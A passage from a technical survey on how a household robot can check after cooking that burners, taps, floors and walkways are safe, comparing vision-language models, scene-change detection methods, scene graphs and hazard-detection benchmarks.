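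These failures are consistent with Google's 93%, because Fu and colleagues did not test Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and tracking a moving needle is harder than reading a still one. The knob is still at the end of a task, but some of the models got even the starting value wrong on the linear gauge, so movement was not the only difficulty.

A robot should therefore read the knob's position from pictures taken after it has let go. A video of the turn may show that the knob moved, but these results give little reason to trust a model's estimate of how far. Fu and colleagues recommend using a vision-language model to recognise the type of instrument, conventional software to find the edges and measure positions, and fixed rules to reject impossible readings. For a burner, a rule could reject any knob angle outside its range of travel.

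### Getting the meaning from the manual

An angle of 90 degrees means nothing until the robot knows what the hob does at 90 degrees. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, obtain this knowledge from the manual. Their system, ApBot, uses a vision-language model to turn the text into a state machine, which is a list of the states an appliance can be in and the actions that lead from one to another:

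M = ⟨S, A, T, S_g⟩

S is the set of states, each described by variables such as power, time and temperature. A is the set of actions, T specifies which state follows from each action, and S_g contains the states that satisfy the user's request. Some actions, such as pressing "Menu", go directly to a particular state, while others, such as pressing "+" or "−", move a variable to a neighbouring value. A program checks the format of the result and has the model regenerate faulty parts up to three times.

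ApBot then finds the controls on the real panel. Three detectors draw boxes around distinct regions, buttons and dials, and printed text. ApBot removes the duplicates, and the vision-language model matches each remaining box to an action from the manual. If no box matches an action, ApBot drops that action from its model of the appliance.

After acting, ApBot takes a new picture, infers the current value of the variable it meant to change, and compares it with the expected value. This is the part of ApBot most relevant to an end-of-task check. Inferring the value is better than asking whether the action succeeded, because a specific answer such as "the time is 20 minutes" can be checked against the plan. If the values differ, ApBot steps the variable through its whole range to learn how the control behaves. It may find, for example, that each press adds ten minutes and that the timer returns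 to zero after sixty. Trying every setting is harmless on a timer, but a robot shouldn't do it with a gas knob.

Zhang and colleagues tested ApBot on 30 simulated appliances with ten instructions each, where it succeeded more often than vision-language models that chose the actions directly. Its performance dropped sharply when it could not correct itself after each action. Of 18 failures they examined, 15 came from errors in the model of the appliance or in the goal, and 3 from linking an action to the wrong place on the panel. They also ran ApBot on a real blender, induction cooker and water dispenser. In the simulation, however, ApBot received the appliance's state as text, such as "time is set to 30 min", so those results do not show whether it can read a panel, a weakness that Gao and colleagues criticise.

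Their own benchmark requires models to use pictures. In one of its tests, the program interferes during a task by opening a door, turning a knob or changing what is on a screen. The model receives the manual, the instruction, the plan, the past actions and a current picture, and must choose the next action. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 31.7% of the time and GPT-5 29.6%, and no model exceeded 32%. ApBot reached 7.0%. These figures can't serve as error rates for reading a state, because a model can see that the door is open and still choose the wrong action.

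Models also had difficulty locating parts. When they had to draw a box around a part named in the manual, the best average overlap with the correct box was 12% (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover). With an error that large, a robot could take a close-up of the wrong knob. When Gao and colleagues ran all the steps in sequence, no model completed any task.

Many homes no longer have their appliance manuals. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices*, tested what models can do without them. Their benchmark, VGEBench, has 968 devices in 26 categories, each shown in eight views. A model chooses a view, a point in the picture and an action such as pressing or rotating, and a state machine returns the result. Gemini 3 Flash completed 54.3% of the tasks, the next best model 16.7%, and GPT-5-mini 10.8%.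 In a sample of 149 tasks, people completed 74.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.4%.

Most of this success came from trial and error. Gemini 3 Flash eventually completed 62.9% of the individual steps in these tasks, but only 12.9% in the fewest possible moves. An end-of-task check can't rely on experimenting, because turning a knob changes the state the robot is trying to read. As with RealAppliance, the main visual difficulty was finding the exact part. With the picture scaled to 1,000 units wide, Gemini 3 Flash's points were on average 109 units from the nearest correct part, and GPT-5-mini's were 179 units away. Zheng and colleagues used clean pictures of single devices, without the clutter and changing light of a kitchen.

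A household robot returns to the same hob every evening, an advantage that these tests leave out. When the robot first arrives, a resident could confirm which knob controls which burner and where "off" is. The robot could then save close-ups of each burner lit and unlit. After that, it would only have to recognise a familiar panel instead of interpreting a new one.

### Working through the pasta burner

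The pasta robot has turned the knob of the front left burner towards "off" and put the pot on the counter, so nothing covers the burner. The robot needs separate pictures of the knob and the burner.

To check the knob, the robot first views the whole control panel, including the small symbols that show which burner each knob controls. A tight crop would lose those symbols, and cropping brought only modest gains in *FailBench*. The robot then identifies the right knob and takes a close-up from directly in front. To check for a flame, it needs a view of the whole burner ring, preferably against a dark background because a low blue flame is hard to see against bright steel. Finding such a view is a separate problem.

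How close the robot must get depends on how much error it can accept. Suppose the valve is closed only when the pointer is within 5 degrees of the mark, and the model's points can be wrong by 3 pixels. If the pointer is 30 pixels long in the image, the measured angle can be off by about 6 degrees (arctan 3/30). A reading of 3 degrees could then mean a closed valve or a slightly open one, so the program should record "cannot tell". If the pointer is 150 pixels long, the error is about 1 degree, and the same reading means the valve is closed.

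The questions should be about what is in the picture. "Did the robot turn off the burner?" invites the model to judge the action, and it may answer from the robot's movements. These are more suitable:

- Which mark does the pointer on this knob point to: "off", another mark, or can you not tell?
- Is there a flame anywhere on this burner ring: yes, no, or can you not tell?

The prompts in *STATUS Bench* forced a choice between numbered options, with no answer for a pointer hidden behind a spoon handle. However, offering a third option doesn't ensure that a model will choose it when it should. The program should therefore also record "cannot tell" in the following cases, whatever the model answers:

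- Part of the burner ring, the pointer or the "off" mark is outside the picture, hidden or lost in glare.
- The range of possible knob angles includes both open and closed positions.
- The answer changes when the program lists the same options in a different order.
- The model gives the same answer for a stored picture of this burner in the opposite state.

The last test addresses the errors that Ukai and colleagues found. If the model reports "no flame" for a stored picture of the lit burner, the same answer for the current picture is no evidence that the burner is off. A model that passes can still be wrong about the current picture, because the flame may be lower than in the stored one.

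The program can then combine the two readings.

| | No flame | Flame | Cannot tell whether there is a flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knob at "off"** | Burner off | Burner on; the valve may be broken | Cannot tell |
| **Knob not at "off"** | Hazard: gas may be escaping | Burner on | Hazard: the valve may be open |
| **Cannot read the knob** | Cannot tell | Burner on | Cannot tell |

Only one of the nine combinations allows the robot to report that the burner is off. In the three "cannot tell" cells, it should take another picture or get the state some other way, for instance from a hob that reports it. It should not turn the knob again just to get a clearer answer, because it might force a knob that is already at "off", or turn the wrong knob and open another burner. A report of "burner off" covers only the flame and the knob. The iron grate above the burner can stay hot for several minutes,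 enough to burn someone, and it looks the same hot or cold.

For a tap, the robot can usually see whether water is leaving the spout, so it can use the lever's position only as supporting evidence. A steady stream appears in every picture that includes the spout, but a picture can miss a drip. A drop takes about 0.2 seconds to fall 20 cm into the sink. If one falls every two seconds, a single picture has roughly a one in ten chance of catching it in the air, and five pictures taken at random moments have about a 41% chance of catching at least one. A ten-second video would include several drops, but the program has to examine enough frames to find them. Ten evenly spaced frames, the number RoboJev uses, could miss them all.

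## Comparing the scene before and after the task

If a robot records the kitchen before it starts a task and again when it stops, a program can find the differences between the two recordings and examine only those. The comparison can reveal a puddle on a floor that was dry when the robot arrived. The robot can check knobs and taps without this comparison because it has their locations, but a puddle could be anywhere and isn't listed in the robot's plan.

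### Observed and expected changes

Let D be the set of changes that the program observes between the recordings, and E the set of changes that the effect trace predicts. Subtracting each set from the other gives two lists:

unexplained changes = D − E

missing changes = E − D

Suppose that at the end of the pasta evening the water is off and the cupboard door is closed, but a low flame is burning on the stove, there is a puddle by the sink, and the stool is in the walkway. The two lists depend on when the robot made the first recording.

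| | First recording made before the task | First recording made just before the three shutting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed (D) | Pasta in bowl, pot on counter, stool in walkway, burner lit, floor wet | Water stopped, door closed |
| Expected (E) | Pasta in bowl, pot on counter, stool in walkway | Water stopped, door closed, flame out |
| Unexplained (D − E) | Burner lit, floor wet | None |
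| Missing (E − D) | None | Flame out |

Comparing the final scene with either recording reveals the faulty shutdown. The recording from before the task shows no flame, so the one still burning at the end is unexplained. The recording from the start of the shutdown shows the same flame, which should have gone out. Only the comparison with the earlier recording reveals the puddle, because the water was already on the floor when the robot began shutting things off. A robot should therefore keep both recordings.

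Neither list contains the stool. The robot dragged it into the walkway and never put it back, so its new position matches the effect trace's prediction. An expected change can still be dangerous, so the program also has to test the changes that appear in both D and E against the safety conditions. Alternatively, E could contain only the changes that the robot is allowed to leave behind, such as the pot on the counter.

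Room rearrangement, an older robotics problem, needs no set E of expected changes. In *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021), Weihs, Deitke and colleagues had an agent explore a simulated room, changed some of the objects, and required the agent to restore the original arrangement. Every difference from that arrangement was an error, whereas some differences after dinner are intended results of the task.

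### Pairs of images

The simplest way to find what changed is to subtract the photograph taken before the task from the one taken after and mark the pixels that differ. This works only if the camera returns to the same position. Suppose the robot stops 2 cm to one side of where it took the first picture, and its camera has a focal length of 600 pixels. An object 1 m away shifts by 12 pixels (600 × 0.02 ÷ 1), but a wall 3 m away shifts by only 4. No single correction lines up both, so the edges of unmoved objects look like changes.

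Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SceneDiff*, correct for this with depth. A pretrained model estimates the camera positions and the distance to every visible point in both videos. The program pairs frames that show mostly the same surfaces, then calculates where each point from the earlier frame should appear in the later one and how far away it should be:

depth difference = depth in the later frame − depth expected from the earlier frame

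If the stool's seat should be 1.5 m away and the later frame has a depth of 2.4 m there, the difference is +0.9 m and the stool has gone. A negative difference means that something is nearer than expected, but this is ambiguous because the object may be new or may only block the view from the new position. The program therefore relies on positive differences and runs the comparison in both directions, since an object that is new in the later frame gives a positive difference when the program checks that frame against the earlier one.

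The program also compares visual features, averages the scores over each object's outline, and labels the changed objects as added, removed or moved. It needs these features to detect the puddle, since Wu and colleagues suggest that depth alone may miss flat or very small objects. But the features also vary with the light. In one pair of videos with a strong lighting change, the method wrongly marked pillows and a quilt as changed. A robot that starts cooking in daylight and finishes after dark would have the same problem, and a new shadow on the tiles can resemble water. Switching on the same lamps for both recordings would help.

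The SceneDiff benchmark has 350 pairs of real videos with 1,009 changed objects. People filmed 200 pairs in varied places, and the other 150 come from first-person cooking videos. The table gives average precision from 0 to 100, which is high only if a method finds most of the changed objects and reports few false changes. For the per-scene scores, a method must also recognise the same object across frames.

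| Method | Varied, per image | Kitchen, per image | Varied, per scene | Kitchen, per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneDiff | 43.8 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Detector for image pairs, fine-tuned | 24.5 | 16.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Vision-language model | 7.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 3D map comparison (3DGS-CD) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Every method did worse in the kitchens, which were more cluttered. Wu and colleagues also had to convert the answers of the vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, into outlines, which may have lowered its score, so they checked by hand which objects it had named. In the kitchens it correctly named 42 of the 327 changed objects but made 792 predictions, so about 95% of its predictions were wrong. A newer model might do better, but a robot with a similar error rate would mostly inspect things that had not changed.

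These scores probably underestimate how well a household robot would do, because the two videos in each pair follow different camera paths and a robot can repeat its own. SceneDiff took an average of 159 seconds per pair on a data-centre processor, so the robot should check the burner directly before it starts the comparison.

### Three-dimensional maps

A 3D map combines all the photographs from one visit. Many recent methods build the map with Gaussian splatting, which represents a room as a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. An optimiser adjusts the ellipsoids until images rendered from the map match the photographs.

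Many different sets of ellipsoids can fit the same photographs, so two maps of an unchanged room still differ. *From Pixels to Primitives* (Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the ellipsoids directly and scores geometry and appearance separately, so its method can distinguish an added object from a surface that has only changed colour.

*GS-Pool* (Keren-Gil, Gain and Marais, 2026) detects changes object by object. It outlines objects in the photographs and assigns the ellipsoids in each map to them. It compares each object's geometry, colour and visual features across the two maps, and also compares pictures rendered from one visit's map with real photographs from the other visit. It sets the room's threshold for change using the objects that stayed in place, so that only about one of them should exceed it by chance.

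On PASLCD, a benchmark of ten indoor and outdoor scenes, GS-Pool scored 0.75 and the method of Galappaththige and colleagues scored 0.64. The score is the area where the predicted and true changes overlap, divided by the area that either covers. The photographs contributed most to GS-Pool's result, which fell to 0.65 without them. In one scene, somebody had emptied a glass without moving it. The glass ranked near the middle of all the objects in the room by geometry and colour, but near the top by the photographs. A robot should therefore keep its original pictures along with the map.

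To compare two maps, a program first has to register them, or place both in the same coordinates. An error of half a degree shifts a point that is 4 m away by about 3.5 cm, more than the gap beside a slightly open door. Keren-Gil and colleagues tested the arrangement a household robot would use, fitting the map from the second visit to a fixed first map. The score fell only from 0.751 to 0.727, so registration is not the main weakness on this benchmark.

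The way GS-Pool handles object size is a bigger problem. It gives no result for roughly the smallest quarter of the objects because they contain too few ellipsoids, and a burner knob could easily be one of them. It also discards the largest object if that object contains more than half of the relevant ellipsoids. This object is usually the floor, walls and ceiling combined, so if the outlining model does not separate the puddle from the floor, GS-Pool discards the puddle too.

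Lighting causes false alarms here too. When Keren-Gil and colleagues compared recordings of unchanged scenes under different light, GS-Pool flagged a median of 0.31% of the pixels as changed. That is about 3,100 pixels in a one-megapixel picture, enough to cover a patch 56 pixels square. This rate is low for a site survey, but a patch of that size could be a spill in a kitchen.

### Scene graphs

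A scene graph like the one REFLECT builds reduces the recording to objects, their states and their relations. The program can then compare "stool beside cupboard" with "stool in walkway" without lining up pixels, but it has to work out which objects in the two graphs are the same. If the detector labels a pot "pot" before the task and "pan" afterwards, the program reports that one object was removed and another added.

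Identical objects create a different error. In Wu and colleagues' example, a can leaves its place and an identical can moves into it. The recordings look the same as if only the second can had moved. Confusing two identical stools doesn't affect safety, because either one can trip somebody, but confusing two similar bottles matters if one contains water and the other oil.

Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, compare graphs at the start of each subtask. Their references come from earlier occasions when the same subtask was feasible, so the comparison covers what the scene should look like, whatever it looked like an hour ago. The similarity of two graphs is the average of three parts:

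S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) ÷ 3

S_node is the sum of the matched objects' similarities, which take their states into account, divided by the number of distinct objects across both graphs. S_edge is the number of matching relations divided by the number of distinct relations. S_struc falls when matched objects have different numbers of relations. If no reference meets the similarity threshold, which is 0.85 in the main experiments, a language model checks the differences and either approves the scene or lists what to change.

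The method completed 72.0% of the tasks in RoboFail's simulated failure scenarios, compared with 67.8% for a version of REFLECT that checks after each subtask. In a separate test, it detected 94.0% of failures, but only 70.3% when Yu and colleagues left out the relations. Those scenarios contain only failures, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. Comparing whole pictures by the similarity of their CLIP vectors resulted in only 2% of tasks being completed.

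Averaging over the whole graph suits a subtask with a few relevant objects. In a graph with only a mug and a coffee machine, an extra cup lowers S_node to about two thirds. But if a kitchen graph has 20 objects and 30 relations, and the only change is a puddle on the floor, S_node is 20/21, S_edge is 30/31 and S_struc is nearly 1. S is then about 0.97, so the kitchen passes. A burner that changes from "off" to "on" might alter S even less, because it adds no object or relation. An end-of-task check should list the objects and relations that differ instead of averaging over the graph.

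Using earlier references is still attractive because it could reveal an oil bottle that was already on the hob when the robot arrived. A manufacturer could treat "leave the kitchen" as one more subtask and compare the room with kitchens that the robot left safe on previous evenings. However, in Yu and colleagues' system, every scene that the language model approves becomes a new reference. If the model once approved a kitchen with the bottle on the hob, similar kitchens would then pass without being examined.

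### Adding a picture of the intended result

An image can also show the expected changes. In *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a robot generates short videos of its next action, starting from its current camera view. A vision-language model rejects videos in which the wrong object moves or something impossible happens. The last frame of the chosen video becomes the target image.

After the action, the model receives the start image, the current image and the target image. The prompt has four steps:

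- List the physical conditions that the action implies. For "insert", the object must be inside the cavity and flush with it.
- Compare the start and current images to find what changed.
- Check the conditions in the current image.
- Compare the current image with the target.

Comparing the start image with the current image shows what changed, and comparing it with the target image shows what should have changed. The result of the check is "success" or "failure" with a reason. If nothing moved, the expected change is missing. If the robot moved the wrong block, the expected change is missing and there is also an unexplained one. Knowing which of these happened helps the robot choose a repair.

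The verdicts were 98.8% accurate with the target image and 92.9% accurate without it. These figures match 84 and 79 correct verdicts on the 85 actions in the robot's longer tasks, so the target image probably corrected about five errors. Both figures are plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy. The tests used rigid objects on a tabletop. They also used one fixed camera, which avoids the alignment problem a mobile robot has.

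For draining the pasta, the generated target image would show the pot in the sink. If the real pot is in the sink but there is water on the floor, the model could correctly answer "success", because the prompt covers only the intended object. A household version would also need an instruction to list every other difference between the current and target images. That instruction alone would not make the check safe, because the video generator might add a false puddle to the target or leave out a real one. The start image is a better reference for anything the action was not supposed to change.

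### Measuring the walkway

A stool that has moved 40 cm may or may not be in the way. The robot can determine this from geometry, without using a model to judge. It measures the distance to surfaces around it, fits a plane to the floor and divides the plane into small squares. A square is free if the robot has seen bare floor there, occupied if something stands on it or hangs low over it, and unknown otherwise.

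For every free square, the program calculates the distance to the nearest square that isn't free. Twice that distance is approximately the width of the passage there. It then searches for the route from the door to the sink whose narrowest point is as wide as possible:

clearance = the maximum over all routes of (the minimum along the route of 2 × distance to the nearest obstacle)

Suppose the walkway is 110 cm wide before the task, and the robot leaves a 35 cm wide stool 20 cm from the counter. The wider gap is now 110 − 35 − 20 = 55 cm, half the original clearance. The *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design*, US rules written mainly for public and commercial buildings, require accessible walking surfaces to be at least 36 inches (91.5 cm) wide. They allow 32 inches (81.5 cm) over a stretch of up to 24 inches (61 cm), but the 55 cm gap is narrower than that too.

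Private homes often have passages narrower than the standard. If a walkway was already 78 cm wide before the robot arrived, the robot should report only further narrowing, because repeating the same alarm every evening would be useless. The standard also covers only whether people can get through, not whether they might trip. A stool in a very wide hall can leave 92 cm clear on one side and still trip someone in the dark, so the robot should put it back even when the passage is wide enough.

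This check doesn't work for thin cables. The program might treat anything lower than 2 cm as floor, so that measurement noise doesn't fill the map with false obstacles. The map would then omit a cable 7 mm thick, and the measured clearance would stay at 110 cm. Lowering the limit to 5 mm would bring back the noise, and if the cable was detected, the map would show the whole passage as blocked, with zero clearance. The robot instead needs to look for cables in colour images taken from close up, because at 2 m the camera from the earlier example would show this cable only about 2 pixels wide.

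A puddle is flat, so a wet walkway can have the same clearance as a dry one. Reflections from the water may disturb the depth sensor and leave a hole in the map, but polished dry tiles can do that too. The sensor may also measure the surface behind clear glass, so that a bottle on the floor or a closed glass door looks like free space. Treating squares without a reliable measurement as unknown prevents some of these misses. It doesn't help when the sensor returns a plausible but wrong distance, so a walkway should never be counted as safe to walk on just because it measures wide enough.

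### Where the comparison fails

The comparison misses a hazard that is present in both recordings. If the oil bottle was on the hob at the start and is still there at the end, D doesn't contain it, however accurate the cameras are. The comparison can also miss a gradual hazard if the robot replaces its first recording every evening. A rug that creeps 2 cm a day towards the hob never moves far enough between two recordings to exceed the threshold. Comparing the latest recording with an older one that a resident has approved would reveal the total movement.

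D includes changes made by people, but the recordings don't show who made each change. While the robot cooks, a resident may lay the table, take off a coat and put a kettle on the second burner. All of these changes are unexplained, and most don't concern the robot. The program can discard the harmless ones by testing each change against safety rules, but the robot still has to ask the resident about the kettle.

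Other states, such as a hot grate or an open gas valve without a flame, look almost the same before and after. Wu and colleagues built SceneDiff to find objects that move, appear or disappear, and they leave changes of state, such as bread becoming toast, to future work. Comparing a burner directly with its stored close-ups suits such cases better than comparing whole rooms.

The robot can't compare a place that it never recorded. On its first tour of the kitchen, it records the closed door of the pasta cupboard but not the shelves behind it, and it may miss the floor on the far side of the counter. If it later finds water on that floor, it can't tell whether the water is new. It should mark such places as "not compared" instead of "unchanged". The robot can leave fewer such places by recording each area when it first comes into view, before touching anything. It must judge the rest from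 the later picture alone.

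## Searching for hazards that are on no list

When a robot has no earlier recording of a place, it has to rely on its current view and an open question, such as "What in this kitchen could hurt somebody?" This question can also catch hazards that are missing from the robot's list. Suppose a bread knife sticks out over the edge of the counter in the pasta kitchen, and a towel lies beside the lit burner. Neither hazard follows from the recipe, and comparing recordings won't reveal them if both were already there when the robot arrived. The open question might, although the answer might also include the kettle, the vinegar and the window.

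### Labelling every object in the room

*Don't forget to put the milk back!* (Mullen, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafetyDetect, a set of 1,000 simulated home scenes in which a robot has to find hazards without being told where to look. Each scene uses one of seven homes and contains up to five hazards from 13 classes, including spills, tripping hazards, a stove left on, spoiled food and medicine within a child's reach. The classes come mainly from injury statistics and interviews with ten people.

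The method turns a scene graph into short lines of text, one for each object. Each line names the object, the room it is in and the surface it rests on, as in "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor". GPT-4 labels each line "normal", "unsafe", "unsanitary" or "unsafe for children" before giving a reason. The table compares this method with simpler versions.

| Input | What the model does | Hazards found (%) |
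|---|---|---|
| List of objects, with examples | Labels each item | 12.4 |
| Description of the scene, with examples | Labels the contents | 21.5 |
| Scene graph | Picks out the hazards | 18.8 |
| Scene graph, with examples | Picks out the hazards | 38.8 |
| Scene graph | Labels every line | 83.2 |
| Scene graph, with examples | Labels every line | 94.0 |
| Scene graph, with examples that include reasons | Labels every line | 96.0 |

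A list of objects is not enough, because a knife is safe in a drawer but dangerous on the floor. But the graph accounts for only part of the improvement. With the same graph and examples, GPT-4 found 38.8% of the hazards when asked to pick them out and 94.0% when asked to label every line. SafetyDetect's high score therefore depends on replacing one open question with many small ones, so that the model can't skip an object and nobody has to predict which objects will be dangerous.

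The 96.0% assumes perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the graph. Mullen and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot in a single room with few objects, where another program built the graph from images. The robot found 89.1% of the hazards over 20 trials, but the program often failed to detect spills. When they trained that program on simulated images and used its graphs in the simulator, the figure was 82.1%. They used language models from 2023 or earlier and left models that take images directly to future work. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried a version in which the model first builds the graph itself from a photograph of a laboratory.

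The text format also loses information. As Mullen and colleagues point out, "box INSIDE livingroom ON floor" is the same line whether the box stands against the wall or in the doorway. The pasta robot's stool, knife and towel have the same problem. "Knife ON counter" doesn't show how close the knife is to the edge, and "towel ON counter" doesn't show how close the towel is to the flame. A graph for an end-of-task check would need to include those distances.

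There is also no false-alarm rate to compare with the 96.0%. The simulator's designers had made new objects by stacking existing ones, which left strange relations in the graph, and GPT-4 flagged many of them. Mullen and colleagues noticed few real false alarms, but could not easily separate them from these flags.

### Finding the relevant objects before judging

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, work from pictures and do measure false alarms. Their model receives a photograph of a room and an instruction, and judges whether carrying out the instruction would be dangerous. Heating food in the microwave, for instance, is dangerous if the bowl is metal. Lu, who also led the work on *IS-Bench*, argues with her colleagues that vision-language models know such rules but don't look at the right part of a cluttered picture. HomeGuard therefore has to draw boxes before it judges:

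(target boxes, constraint boxes) = locate(image, instruction)

(verdict, explanation) = judge(image, instruction, target boxes, constraint boxes)

A target is something the robot will handle, such as the stove it is about to light. A constraint is a background object that makes the action dangerous, such as a towel beside the stove. For each box, the model also records the object's relevant state, for example its material, temperature or position.

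The training set has 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes. To make them, one model invented a hazard for a real photograph and another edited it in. For many scenes there is also a safe counterpart with the same instruction, in which a ceramic bowl might replace the metal one. HomeGuard first learned the format from about a fifth of the data by imitating worked answers. On the rest, it produced 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those with the highest reward:

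reward = format + verdict + 0.5 × description + 2 × safety principle + 2 × (target overlap + constraint overlap)

The overlaps measure how well the boxes match the correct ones. Naming the right safety principle from a list of 33 counts twice as much as the verdict.

Lu and colleagues tested the model on 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes. The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from the shares of unsafe and safe scenes that were flagged.

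| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged (%) | Hazard described correctly (%) | Safe scenes flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 61.0 | 25.2 | 81.1 |
| HomeGuard's starting model | 67.6 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 39.4 | 55.2 | 66.4 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly as many unsafe scenes as HomeGuard, but it also flagged more than half of the safe ones. In about 16% of unsafe scenes, HomeGuard described a different hazard from the annotated one or described the annotated one too vaguely. A robot that acted on such an alarm might move the wrong object.

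The boxes mainly prevent false alarms. When Lu and colleagues trained a smaller version without rewards for accurate boxes, it still flagged 91% of the unsafe scenes, but its false alarm rate rose from 22% to 42%. The larger model did less well on other researchers' scenes. In one set, it flagged 77.6% of the unsafe scenes and 25.0% of the safe ones. In another set, it flagged 80.8% and 30.7%. Its balanced accuracy on these scenes was about 75%, similar to that of the best success detectors on unfamiliar recordings.

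HomeGuard judges a scene before the robot acts, and its training scenes reflect this. The prompt for creating them defines a hazard as something that matters only when somebody performs a particular action. It also excludes accidents in progress and their aftermath, both of which an end-of-task check has to look for.

After finishing its work, a robot could give HomeGuard the likely next action as an instruction. "Leave the kitchen for the night" fits the principle against unattended heat, and "walk from the door to the sink" fits the one against slippery floors. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and the robot would again need a list, this time of likely next actions. Drawing boxes before judging would transfer more easily, as would training on pairs of pictures that differ only in the hazard, such as a knife at the counter's edge in one and in the middle of the counter in the other.

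### Who thinks up the hazards

An open search can look better than it is if the test contains only hazards that a language model readily thinks of. Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Hazards in Daily Life?* when they asked GPT-4 for dangerous household scenes and it proposed similar ones: moving scissors to a drawer, putting scissors into a box and storing scissors safely.

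Copies of the model proposed more varied scenes when they had different roles, such as gardener, engineer or homemaker, and exchanged ideas. Each copy started from a random object and proposed a scene, then read the others' proposals and made new ones. A measure of the overlap in wording between proposals fell from 0.217 to 0.043. Most of the improvement came from the exchange of ideas, since assigning roles without it barely helped.

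The 111 resulting scenes are still unevenly spread across the 11 hazard classes. Tripping hazards appear in 32 scenes and sharp objects in 29, but chemicals appear in only one. No class covers a heat source left on, although the paper cites unattended equipment as the cause of 31% of cooking fires. The setup partly explains these gaps. The objects came from a library of 44 types that includes ovens and toasters but no hob or tap. The prompt also limited the model to problems that a one-armed robot could fix and ruled out cleaning an object, so the model was unlikely to suggest a puddle.

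Song and colleagues then had GPT-4 find the hazards from a text description of each scene. Its first answer matched the intended problem 76% of the time, and one of its first three answers did so 82% of the time. Everyday clutter caused most of the errors. These figures are probably too high because GPT-4 also invented the hazards, so the test would leave out any that it tends to overlook. All the scenes contained a hazard, so this test doesn't give a false-alarm rate either.

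Injury records are a partial remedy. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model's suggestions with reports from about 100 US hospitals to cover rarer accidents. But hospital reports leave out accidents that injure nobody, such as a flooded kitchen.

### Open questions compared with listed ones

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a side experiment in *HomeGuard*, in which an untrained model judged the same scenes with and without the 33 safety principles in its prompt. Adding the principles raised the share of unsafe scenes it flagged from 66.7% to 71.3%, and the share it described correctly from 33.1% to 47.8%. But it also raised the share of safe scenes it flagged from 29.3% to 35.6%. The general principles led the model to flag more scenes without making it much better at telling safe rooms from unsafe ones. Narrow questions about a known burner or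 tap may have a different effect.

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on indoor hazards with yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions. InternVL3-8B chose the right hazard from four options 92.0% of the time, but its accuracy score for open answers was 66.1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.8% and 76.7. Part of the difference arises because the open questions used videos and panoramas with several hazards, while the others used single images. The open score also does not separate missed hazards from invented ones.

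Training on similar questions widened the gap between multiple-choice and open-answer scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 77.3% to 96.8% on multiple choice but only from 68.2 to 71.6 on open answers. Even small gains on open answers should be read with caution, because GPT-4o did the grading. For a smaller model, the accuracy score given by GPT-4o rose by 11.0 points after training, but the score given by human graders rose by only 2.5.

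The yes/no questions asked whether a scene contained any hazard, and many of the scenes were ordinary rooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 33.9% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably reported hazards in rooms that had none, but Yu and colleagues don't give separate rates for misses and false alarms. The model also did unusually badly on multiple-choice questions, so the format of its answers may have lowered its scores.

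In the pasta kitchen, none of the listed questions covers the towel. If asked a general question about the room, the model may mention the towel but leave out the burner, especially if it stops after a few hazards. An open question also covers only what is in the picture, so HomeSafeBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, has the agent explore the home. False alarms also add up over dozens of objects, as they do over a long list of conditions.

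Yu and colleagues labelled their images with a procedure that could help reduce false alarms. GPT-4o first described each scene without judging it, then listed anything that might be a hazard, and finally rejected any candidates that lacked visible evidence or were ordinary features of a home. A robot could do the same, then take a close-up of each remaining candidate before reporting it.

An open search takes time because it needs a question for every view of the room, whereas checking five listed conditions needs only five short questions about known places. HomeGuard takes about ten seconds per picture, so 30 views would take five minutes. Pu and colleagues save time when monitoring a robot's movements by using a small model to sort video frames into green, yellow and red, and a larger one to examine only the yellow frames. The same arrangement would work for pictures of a kitchen after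 a task, except that the larger model would never examine a hazard the small one had marked green. The robot should therefore check the burner and the other listed conditions first, regardless of the small model's result.

### Whether a bread knife is a hazard

A bread knife on a cutting board is fine in a home with only adults but dangerous if a two-year-old can reach it. Mullen and colleagues labeled such cases "unsafe for children", so that a program can ignore them in a home without any. They also calculated a second score that subtracts reports of hazards that don't matter to the household. GPT-4 scored 96.0% for finding hazards and 90.5% on the second score. FLAN-T5-Large, a smaller model, scored 81.3% for finding hazards but only 51.2% on the second score, because it was much worse at leaving out hazards that didn't matter to the people living there.

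A picture of the kitchen may not show who could be hurt there. When Lu and colleagues filtered their training scenes, they accepted a danger to children only if the picture contained signs of a child, such as toys or a crib. This rule is sensible for labelling images but risky for a robot working in a kitchen, because the crib is usually in another room. The robot should ask about children, pets and anyone who is unsteady on their feet when it first arrives, and ask again when guests come to stay. Some answers will add hazards that no general list covers, such as milk left on a low table within reach of a child with a dairy allergy.

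General principles can also be debatable. One of HomeGuard's 33 principles is to avoid keeping many potted plants in a bedroom because they release carbon dioxide at night, but the person sleeping there releases far more. A resident who gets an alarm about the plants every evening will soon want to turn such alarms off.

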